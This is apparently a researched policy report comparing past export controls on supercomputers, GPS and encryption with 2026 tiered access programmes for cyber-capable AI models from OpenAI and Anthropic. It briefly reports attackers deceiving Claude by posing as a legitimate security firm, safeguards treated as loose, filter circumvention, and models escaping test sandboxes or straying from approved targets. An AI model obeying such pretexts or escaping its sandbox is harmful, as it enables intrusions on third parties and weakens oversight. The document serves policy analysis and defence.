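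The negotiators kept the details of their safeguards secret, but a later American rule shows what such a plan could contain. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 conditions that officials could choose from. The strictest conditions required the buyer's security staff to guard the computer day and night, guided by the manufacturer's representatives on site. The staff also had to approve users, issue passwords and read the usage logs daily.

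A new program ran first in a "development mode", in which its author could change it and the guards could inspect it. Once the guards and the manufacturer's staff had certified that it served an approved purpose, they locked it against changes and let it use the machine's full power. The computer also recorded a statistical profile of each job, which might reveal a weapons calculation passed off as a rainfall model. An independent consultant audited the site every quarter at the buyer's expense. The manufacturer did all the maintenance and controlled the spare parts, and a buyer who broke the rules could lose access to them.

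Some evidence suggests that the supervision in Delhi worked. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites Indian press reports that the weather centre turned away scientists who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray officials, who were trying to sell another machine, offered these reports as proof that the safeguards worked. The episode shows that the rules had some force, but some people may still have got round them, since newspapers could hardly have reported misuse that the guards had missed.

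### The Cray that India never received

Cray built the other machine, priced at $10 million, around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies then argued for two years about safeguards, and India gave up in December 1992. The computer stood in a Wisconsin factory, where Cray used it to test parts for other customers' machines.

India had meanwhile put $10 million into its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers to work on a problem together. By 1993 the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, according to Auerbach, and cost $350,000.

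Such comparisons overstate the Param's performance because they use theoretical speed. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) quotes an engineer who had helped to move the Delhi forecasting program onto the Param. He found the results inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param project disputed his account. But the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, was also planning to buy a Cray in 1996 for high-speed work, even though it had built its own parallel computer.

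The refusal gave India a reason to build a substitute, which was probably worse than the original for some years. Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, counted that as a success, arguing that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Cray's Washington office complained that the government had created a competitor. The Bangalore institute got an American supercomputer from another firm in 1996, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

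### How the thresholds overtook the controls

American officials required licences only for computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the threshold was 195 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that many personal computers exceeded that figure by late 1997.

The government raised the limit from 195 to 1,500 in 1994 and then, for civilian buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia, to 7,000 in 1996, 28,000 in 2000 and 190,000 in 2002 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). That is nearly a thousandfold rise in ten years, or about one doubling a year. Chips that double in power every eighteen months improve only about a hundredfold in the same time. The limit had to rise faster because manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine.

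Raising the limit also lifted restrictions on computers that customers already had. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), buyers no longer had to obey a licence's special conditions once their model could be exported without an individual licence. This may be why the American security arrangements in Delhi ended that year. American officials had opposed selling a Cray to a secret Israeli site that no American could enter, but the machine no longer needed a security plan after the limit later rose to 7,000 MTOPS, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

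Commerce Department officials argued to Congress that they had no choice, because nobody could control the spread of computers below 4,000 MTOPS, and below 7,000 MTOPS a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design. Iraq had built its arsenal without supercomputers, and the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules.

In 1998, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) objected in *Export Controls* that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 decision to loosen controls had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. GAO's own analysis suggested that countries such as Russia and China could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. If GAO was right, the government loosened its controls before competition forced it to.

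Some machines also reached buyers who should not have had them. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military institute. That machine went back to the United States. The Commerce Department reported favourable results from all 17 checks it completed on exported computers in 1997. But inspectors verified only where a computer was, not how its owner used it, according to another of GAO's *Export Controls* reports.

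By 2000 the evidence that the controls had failed was much stronger. Engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) includes a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, so they were not perfect substitutes for single machines. But officials who licensed single machines could not supervise someone who bought a hundred personal computers and connected them.

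In 2006, the Commerce Department replaced the MTOPS measure and removed the separate section on high-performance computers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). It kept the requirement for security plans, which was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. By 2005, according to Dhekne, the weather centre in Delhi had been running its forecasts for five years on a computer from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the laboratory that operated the CIRUS reactor.

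### A blurred signal for everyone

The United States could not choose who used its satellite navigation system, the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS satellites broadcast the time and their own positions, and a receiver works out where it is from how long the signals take to arrive. The receiver sends nothing back, so the operator does not know who is using the signals.

The Pentagon designed GPS with a precise signal for the military and a coarser one for everybody else. President Reagan promised civilians free use in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. But tests showed that the coarse signal was accurate to 20 or 30 metres, much better than its designers had expected, and they worried that enemies could use it to guide missiles.

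In March 1990 the Pentagon therefore began adding small errors to the satellites' clocks in a secret pattern, under a policy called Selective Availability. Radio waves travel 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so even a tiny clock error made positions much less accurate. Military receivers held a cryptographic key that let them subtract the errors, so enforcing the restriction meant guarding the keys. Everyone else could count only on a position within 100 metres, 95% of the time.

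With positions accurate only to 100 metres, a sailor could cross an ocean but not safely follow a narrow channel in fog, and a driver's receiver could show the wrong street. The deliberate errors also affected American soldiers in the Gulf War, because the army was short of military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones. The Pentagon therefore switched the errors off from August 1990 until the middle of 1991.

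Civilians could also remove most of the error themselves, using differential correction. Suppose a receiver on a harbour wall, at a precisely surveyed spot, is exactly 21,000,000 metres from a satellite. If the signal makes the distance look like 21,000,060 metres, the error is 60 metres. A transmitter on the wall broadcasts this figure, and a nearby ship subtracts it from its own measurement. The ship does the same for every other satellite in view, with new corrections every few seconds because the errors keep changing. The method also removes natural errors, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than one using the undegraded signal.

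Surveyors were already comparing readings from pairs of receivers in the 1980s, before the restriction began. By 1996 the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections around the country's coasts and harbours to remove the error that another part of the government had added. The corrected positions were accurate to within 10 metres.

President Clinton announced in 1996 that he meant to end the policy within ten years, and he ended it on the night of 1 May 2000. At a test receiver in Colorado Springs, the radius containing 95% of measured positions shrank from 45 metres to 6.3 metres. The White House said that the military could now deny GPS signals within a chosen region, so it no longer needed to degrade them worldwide. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signals in this way.

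### Encryption with short keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one at a time, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys. American law treated most encryption as a munition until the end of 1996. From 1992, the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was too many for a casual snoop to try in 1992 but not for an intelligence agency. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners.

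The government could not see what happened after export, so it relied on licences and the threat of prosecution. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for about three years because his free encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. They dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which anyone overseas could scan back into a computer.

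Faster computers soon made the permitted products unsafe. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare time on his colleagues' computers to break a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit ones.

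The Clinton administration had proposed a different bargain in April 1993. People could have strong encryption, at home and abroad, if the government held a spare key. The National Security Agency designed a telephone chip called Clipper, which used 80-bit keys and a secret encryption method. The government would split each chip's permanent key between two agencies, and police with legal authority would obtain both halves. With every call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police who intercepted the call could decrypt the block and listen. The receiving chip would not work unless a checksum (a short number that tests whether data are intact) showed that the block was valid.

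In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. He tested a prototype card that used the same system. It could try a block every 38 milliseconds, so finding a fake that passed took about 42 minutes on average. With a fake block, a user could have the government's strong encryption without giving the government a usable key. The delay was too long for most telephone calls but not for stored files or email.

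A longer checksum could have fixed the flaw Blaze found. Clipper's larger problem was that few people, especially foreign customers, wanted a telephone to which the government held a key, and hardly anyone outside the government bought one.

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American software firms were losing sales to these products. A federal appeals court ruled that year that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed firms to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries.

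Many web servers still supported weak encryption after the export limits ended. They had been set up to accept short "export-grade" keys so that they could communicate with foreign browsers, and their operators never turned the option off. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for an export-grade key. The server supplied one, and a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it. The attacker could then work out the key in a few hours on rented computers, for about $100, and read or change the traffic. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's public website. A related attack, Logjam, followed two months later. American users were exposed too, although the export limits had never covered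 them.

### How long the restrictions lasted

| | Supercomputers | Satellite navigation | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Licences above a speed limit, with conditions on use | Deliberate errors in the civilian signal | Short keys in exported products |
| Main period | 1984 to about 2000 | March 1990 to May 2000, with a break for the Gulf War | 40-bit limit from 1992, mostly lifted by January 2000 |
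| Could the government observe use? | Yes, on site, while the conditions applied | No | No, though Clipper would have allowed wiretaps |
| First substitutes | India's Param, by 1991 | Differential correction, before the restriction began | PGP and foreign products, before the 40-bit limit |
| Who bore the cost? | Foreign researchers and American manufacturers | Civilian users, and taxpayers who paid for corrections | Software firms, foreign users and, later, web users everywhere |

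The restrictions lasted from eight to about sixteen years, and in every case people found ways around them well before the government lifted them. Most used things the rules didn't cover, such as ordinary processors, a second receiver or a printed book. The supercomputer controls worked best, during the period when customers could not run the machine without its maker. An AI company that keeps a model on its own servers has similar control over its customers until they can get a comparable model elsewhere.

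It is much harder to say what the restrictions prevented. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 after being refused supercomputers, and nobody has shown whether a Cray in Bangalore would have brought the date forward. It is easier to compare how difficult each policy was to end. The Pentagon controlled the satellites, so it could correct every civilian receiver in the world overnight without modifying any of them. Export-grade encryption was installed on other people's computers, and removing it meant persuading the operators of millions of servers to change their settings, fifteen years after the rule that had put it there.

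## How do AI companies decide who may use their most dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI restricted access to its language models years before any of them could find a serious software flaw. It staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the largest version for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the restriction was much less useful, because two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

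OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and its vetting mainly concerned what an application would do. The programmes of 2026 also check who is asking, because the intended use is less informative in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer repairing the code or from someone planning to break into it.

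### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on a programming task for hours without help. It trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers (automated filters that look for signs of an attack) to catch suspicious activity. These measures also interrupted honest security staff, so the pilot offered fewer interruptions to people who proved their identity and let research teams request an invitation to more permissive models. The programmer Willison (2026) explained on his blog that individuals proved their identity with a photograph of a government identity document, which the company Persona processed.

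On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers, with a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest. This version of GPT-5.4 refused less and could examine a compiled program for flaws without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Access was to depend on clear, objective criteria and increasingly on automated checks, because OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had announced a much narrower scheme a week earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches to the same danger.

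In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had complained about high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The change came days after OpenAI delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because safety tests had shown that it had critical hacking abilities.

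OpenAI has since released Astra, but in late November it still reserved the looser version for Red. OpenAI says Blue members who choose Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 models get the same safeguards as the public, and have to switch to another model, such as GPT-6 Sol, if they want fewer refusals. It says it is working on extending the looser version of Astra to Blue.

The special models now differ from ordinary ones in capability as well as permissiveness. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. By August, OpenAI was also training for capability in GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026)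 reported that OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, one step above its predecessor. OpenAI claims in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) that the model also outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

A stolen top-tier account was therefore more useful to an attacker in November than in May, and OpenAI added checks. Organisations already in Red need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Programs that call the model must normally connect from network addresses the customer has registered, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

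### From Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with organisations whose software many others depend on. On 7 April it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

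Nine days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in OpenAI's programme. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were also on Glasswing's list, so for the largest firms the two companies' policies differed less than the announcements suggested. However, a freelance researcher could apply to OpenAI with a passport but had no comparable route into Glasswing's main group.

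In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually, at least a thousand times as many as its 200 or so partners. It had held back a general release because it did not yet have safeguards that would stop attackers without blocking defenders.

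Anthropic's partial solution, also in June, was to offer one model under two names with different safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or replicating AI models to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Vetted users get Claude Mythos 5, with restrictions lifted for their work. The US government interrupted this arrangement in June by ordering a suspension of both, but Anthropic has kept the division in later versions.

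Fable and Mythos share one model, so someone who gets past Fable's filters reaches the same underlying capability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model from Astra, so getting past Astra's filters doesn't give access to it. An advantage of sharing one model is that Anthropic can correct a mistaken block by changing a customer's permissions, without training anything new.

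Anthropic had meanwhile been running a second scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, it was free, had a single level, and reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. In August the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning code and suggesting patches, and announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it planned a larger programme.

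On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification scheme into one programme with three tiers. All three include Mythos but differ in which tasks it will perform. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access covers tests of systems where a mistake could be disastrous, such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic vets each member with the US government, CNA reported. Glasswing's members moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

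Anthropic has kept changing the programme. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which had fewer escapes from its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In October Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By early December its targets were two days for Defense applicants and two weeks for Red Team applicants, but high demand was causing it to miss the Red Team target. It had also begun accepting applications from firms that want to build the model into defensive products, provided their customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

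Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026.

### The tiers compared

The table gives the terms of the five tiers in late November and early December 2026, drawn mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Anthropic: Defense | Anthropic: Red Team | Anthropic: Specialized |
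|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults and organisations | Businesses, with separate approval | Individuals and organisations | Organisations, up to 75 users | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| Identity checks | Identity document and hardware key, or a business check | Business check and single sign-on | Photo ID, or business registration | Business registration and proof of past security work | Business registration, authority to test critical systems, review with the US government |
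| Permitted tasks | Sorting and assessing flaws, malware analysis, testing patches | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Data retention | Kept unless OpenAI separately agrees otherwise | The same, with extra conditions for GPT-6 Cyber | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
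| Monitoring | Automated filters and misuse monitoring | The same, with more for GPT-6 Cyber | Automated flags, with human review | Automated flags, with human review | Automated flags, with human review |
| Revocation | If account security, plan or eligibility lapses | If the organisation's eligibility ends | At any time, at Anthropic's discretion | At any time, at Anthropic's discretion | At any time, at Anthropic's discretion |
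| Price | A paid plan for individuals | A business account, which does not guarantee entry | A paid plan or API billing | An enterprise plan or API billing | An enterprise plan or API billing |

An exploit is a program or set of inputs that takes advantage of a flaw. A penetration test is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised. Single sign-on lets an employer control all its staff's accounts from one place, so it can cut off access when someone leaves.

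Using the models costs money on top of a plan, though Anthropic and OpenAI both subsidise some of this work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing. Once those ran out, it planned to charge members $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. At those prices, a review in which the model read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750.

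Even the top tiers have limits. Punto Informatico (2026) reported that Specialized Access removes almost all restrictions on security work, but Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage at every level. OpenAI has separate terms for government users and bars them from using the programme for offensive operations.

### One request, tier by tier

Suppose a hospital security engineer reads about a serious flaw in the software behind the hospital's website. Her scanner flags the server as possibly affected. Before taking the site down for repairs, she wants to confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw. She will first build a test on an isolated copy of the server, and may then want to run it on the live one.

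In May, OpenAI published its models' responses to a request almost identical to this one, involving a known flaw in a popular web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as checking the installed version and searching the logs. With trusted access, the same model wrote a working demonstration and a practice server to run it on. When then asked to try it on a live address, it declined and suggested checks that did not involve an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote the live test and confirmed that it worked on the practice server.

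These levels roughly match today's tiers, so the engineer could expect help with the isolated copy at the Blue tier and with the live server at the Red tier. The help she gets also depends on which model she uses. In a November test of remote attacks, Astra with Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI uses the isolated version of the request to check that a new customer's access works, but warns that the model may refuse even when the customer has set everything up correctly.

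Anthropic's public models may block the engineer at the first step. Defense Access explicitly covers validating a vulnerability, which should be enough for testing the isolated copy. Attacking the live server looks more like a penetration test, which falls under Red Team Access, though the line between validating a flaw and developing an exploit for it is not sharp. Specialized Access would add nothing for testing a website. The hospital would need it only for the rare test of a system on which many lives or services depend. Being a critical organisation is not enough to qualify.

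If the hospital hires a testing firm instead, the firm needs its own approval. Anthropic requires the firm to join a tier and then apply separately for each service it sells. OpenAI does not allow ordinary Daybreak members to sell such services and directs them to a partner programme.

The engineer's request doesn't prove that the server belongs to the hospital. OpenAI's example contains only a web address, which an attacker could also type. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but that confirmation is still only the applicant's word. GPT-6 Cyber reportedly stayed within its approved targets in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. This is progress on keeping an agent to its instructions, but it doesn't help if the person giving the instructions lies about who owns the target.

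### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are malicious. If vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, it would keep out 18 malicious people but admit 2, and it would turn away 499 legitimate applicants.

*Attackers admitted: 20 × 10% = 2*

*Legitimate applicants rejected: 9,980 × 5% = 499*

The programme admits 9,483 people, two of whom are attackers. It rejects 517, of whom 499 (97%) had done nothing wrong. Malicious applicants are so rare that even a small error rate among honest people leads to far more honest applicants than attackers being rejected. A company that relaxed its check to avoid rejecting those 499 would let in more attackers, and two may already be too many if each can do what two human experts could not.

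Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt were independent, after three attempts the programme would admit all but about one of the honest applicants, but also five of the 20 attackers instead of two. Real attempts aren't independent, because an honest firm can return with the certificate it lacked and an attacker can learn which forgery failed. OpenAI's support staff will not explain the checks behind a rejection, which makes it harder for attackers to learn but also means honest applicants may not know what to fix.

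Vetting also doesn't stop attackers who steal an approved account instead of applying. If thieves took over one in every thousand legitimate accounts each year, they would gain access to about nine, more than four times the number of attackers who had passed the check. Many of the entry requirements therefore concern logins. Individuals in Daybreak must own a hardware key, a small physical device that a thief would have to steal along with the password. Anthropic requires Defense members to replace their API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December it bans API keys in the Defense tier and requires logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their credentials).

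A case that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows why companies ask users for more than an explanation of their purpose. A group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive testing. They were using a public service, so nobody had vetted them. Anthropic noticed the activity in September and spent ten days tracing and banning the accounts. The evidence comes from the company's own investigation, but CyberCartel reportedly told a similar lie when it claimed to be an authorised red team.

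Vetting would have made that lie harder, though perhaps not too hard for a government. A small testing firm can qualify for consideration in Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and has public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or report from the past year. It must also attest to background checks and other security controls. An intelligence agency could meet these conditions by running a real testing company. Anthropic's other criteria may help, because it also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. But these criteria require judgement, and an honest firm could be refused because of the country it is based in, which it may be unable to change.

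According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them in combination with its other safeguards. The checks have already gone wrong at least once, when OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not guarantee that they would regain access. The fault shows that the software making these decisions can fail for many people at once, though it is not evidence that attackers got in.

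The remaining safeguards vary in strength. In Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude and then approved for Anthropic's original programme a few days later. His approval still excluded ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, but he found this limit closer to a suggestion than a firm control. This is one person's experience of an older version of the programme, but it suggests that once a company has approved someone, it may depend on noticing misuse and closing the account as much as on preventing misuse.

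### Who keeps the records?

Monitoring requires records, and records of security work are unusually sensitive. A log of the hospital engineer's session would contain the flaw, the server's address and a working method for breaking in. Many companies therefore pay for zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their requests. The AI company then has little to examine if it later suspects a customer of an attack.

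Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its original programme, said that organisations with zero retention were not eligible, though some could later set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Anthropic now exempts from this rule organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it is developing a system that would keep the records in cloud storage the customer controls. OpenAI decides on zero retention separately from Daybreak membership, and for GPT-6 Cyber it generally adds a condition called Private Safety Processing. Customers can opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak work.

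Another worry is that one company, Persona, may hold the passports and photographs of many people who know how to break into computers, because it handles identity checks for both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic does not copy these images to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona, for example to consider an appeal. Anthropic also sets how long Persona may keep them. In June it had not disclosed that limit, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*.

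### The cost of being small

A bank that applies for Red Team Access already has most of what Anthropic asks for. It can show a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report, name the head of its testing team, and find certified staff. It probably also issues company laptops and runs background checks on its employees. A two-person testing firm has to buy or arrange many of these things, and a firm less than a year old has to qualify with stronger proof, such as formal accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.

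Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers. The sole maintainer of a widely used piece of free software can get Blue or Defense but can't apply for Red or Red Team, even if a bank that uses the software can. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and an individual needs a paid plan and a suitable hardware key before starting the identity check. Someone who loses the key may lose approval and have to apply again.

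OpenAI's contract is also harder on small firms. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms, the customer is responsible for any resulting third-party claims, and the usual cap on its liability does not apply. A claim that a large bank could absorb might put a two-person firm out of business.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise of clear, objective criteria. Its account-security rules are precise enough to name the models of key it rejects. But it also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure and probably favours organisations that are already well known. Anthropic made no such promise, but its list of acceptable evidence for Red Team gives applicants a better idea of what to prepare. Meeting that list does not guarantee approval.

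Some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far the open models lag behind. If they are a year behind, a Blue member using GPT-6 Sol may still have the better tool, but has to work around refusals that the attacker doesn't face.

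## Has restricted access to cyber models made software safer?

Some software is almost certainly safer because its makers got early access to Mythos. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Progress has been much slower in free software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported there still have no known patch. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from restricting the model, since a general release would have helped defenders too.

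### From a suspected flaw to a repaired device

Finding a flaw is the first of five steps towards making anyone safer. Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library used by billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the credentials a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. A criminal could then host a fake bank website that looked genuine.

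After this discovery, somebody had to confirm that the flaw was real before Anthropic disclosed it privately to wolfSSL's maintainers, who have since written a patch. The patch protects a device only once someone installs it. A browser can update itself overnight, but the owner of a cheap internet-connected camera may never update it.

Anthropic publishes counts for the first four steps from its scan of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update and from Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. The later figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November.

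| Step | What the count measures | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Suspected flaws, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmation | Findings that reviewers judged real | 1,587 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Disclosure | Findings reported to maintainers, some unchecked | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patch | Reported flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Installation | Devices running the fixed version | No figure | No figure |

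In May Anthropic also counted the most serious flaws separately. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

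The 530 include 175 that maintainers had agreed to receive without any outside check. Only the model had rated those as serious, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094. Anthropic projected that its 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws (6,202 × 62.4%). That holds only if the unassessed candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the assessed ones.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. Many maintainers were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

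The first reason should matter less as time passes, and the share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. But 12% is still low, even allowing for reports that were only a few weeks old.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and said this "looks like a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells information about software vulnerabilities. Garrity took his count from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings the company has reported or plans to report. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries in November, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and about 1,650 as duplicates, and had withdrawn 419. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings to its overall total but only 15 fixes to the ledger.

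The ledger's count of 217 fixes is probably much too low. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard, which counts patches separately from the ledger, showed 421 in early September. By November the dashboard showed 629, a gain of 208, while the ledger gained 15. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although a CVE does not prove that a patch exists.

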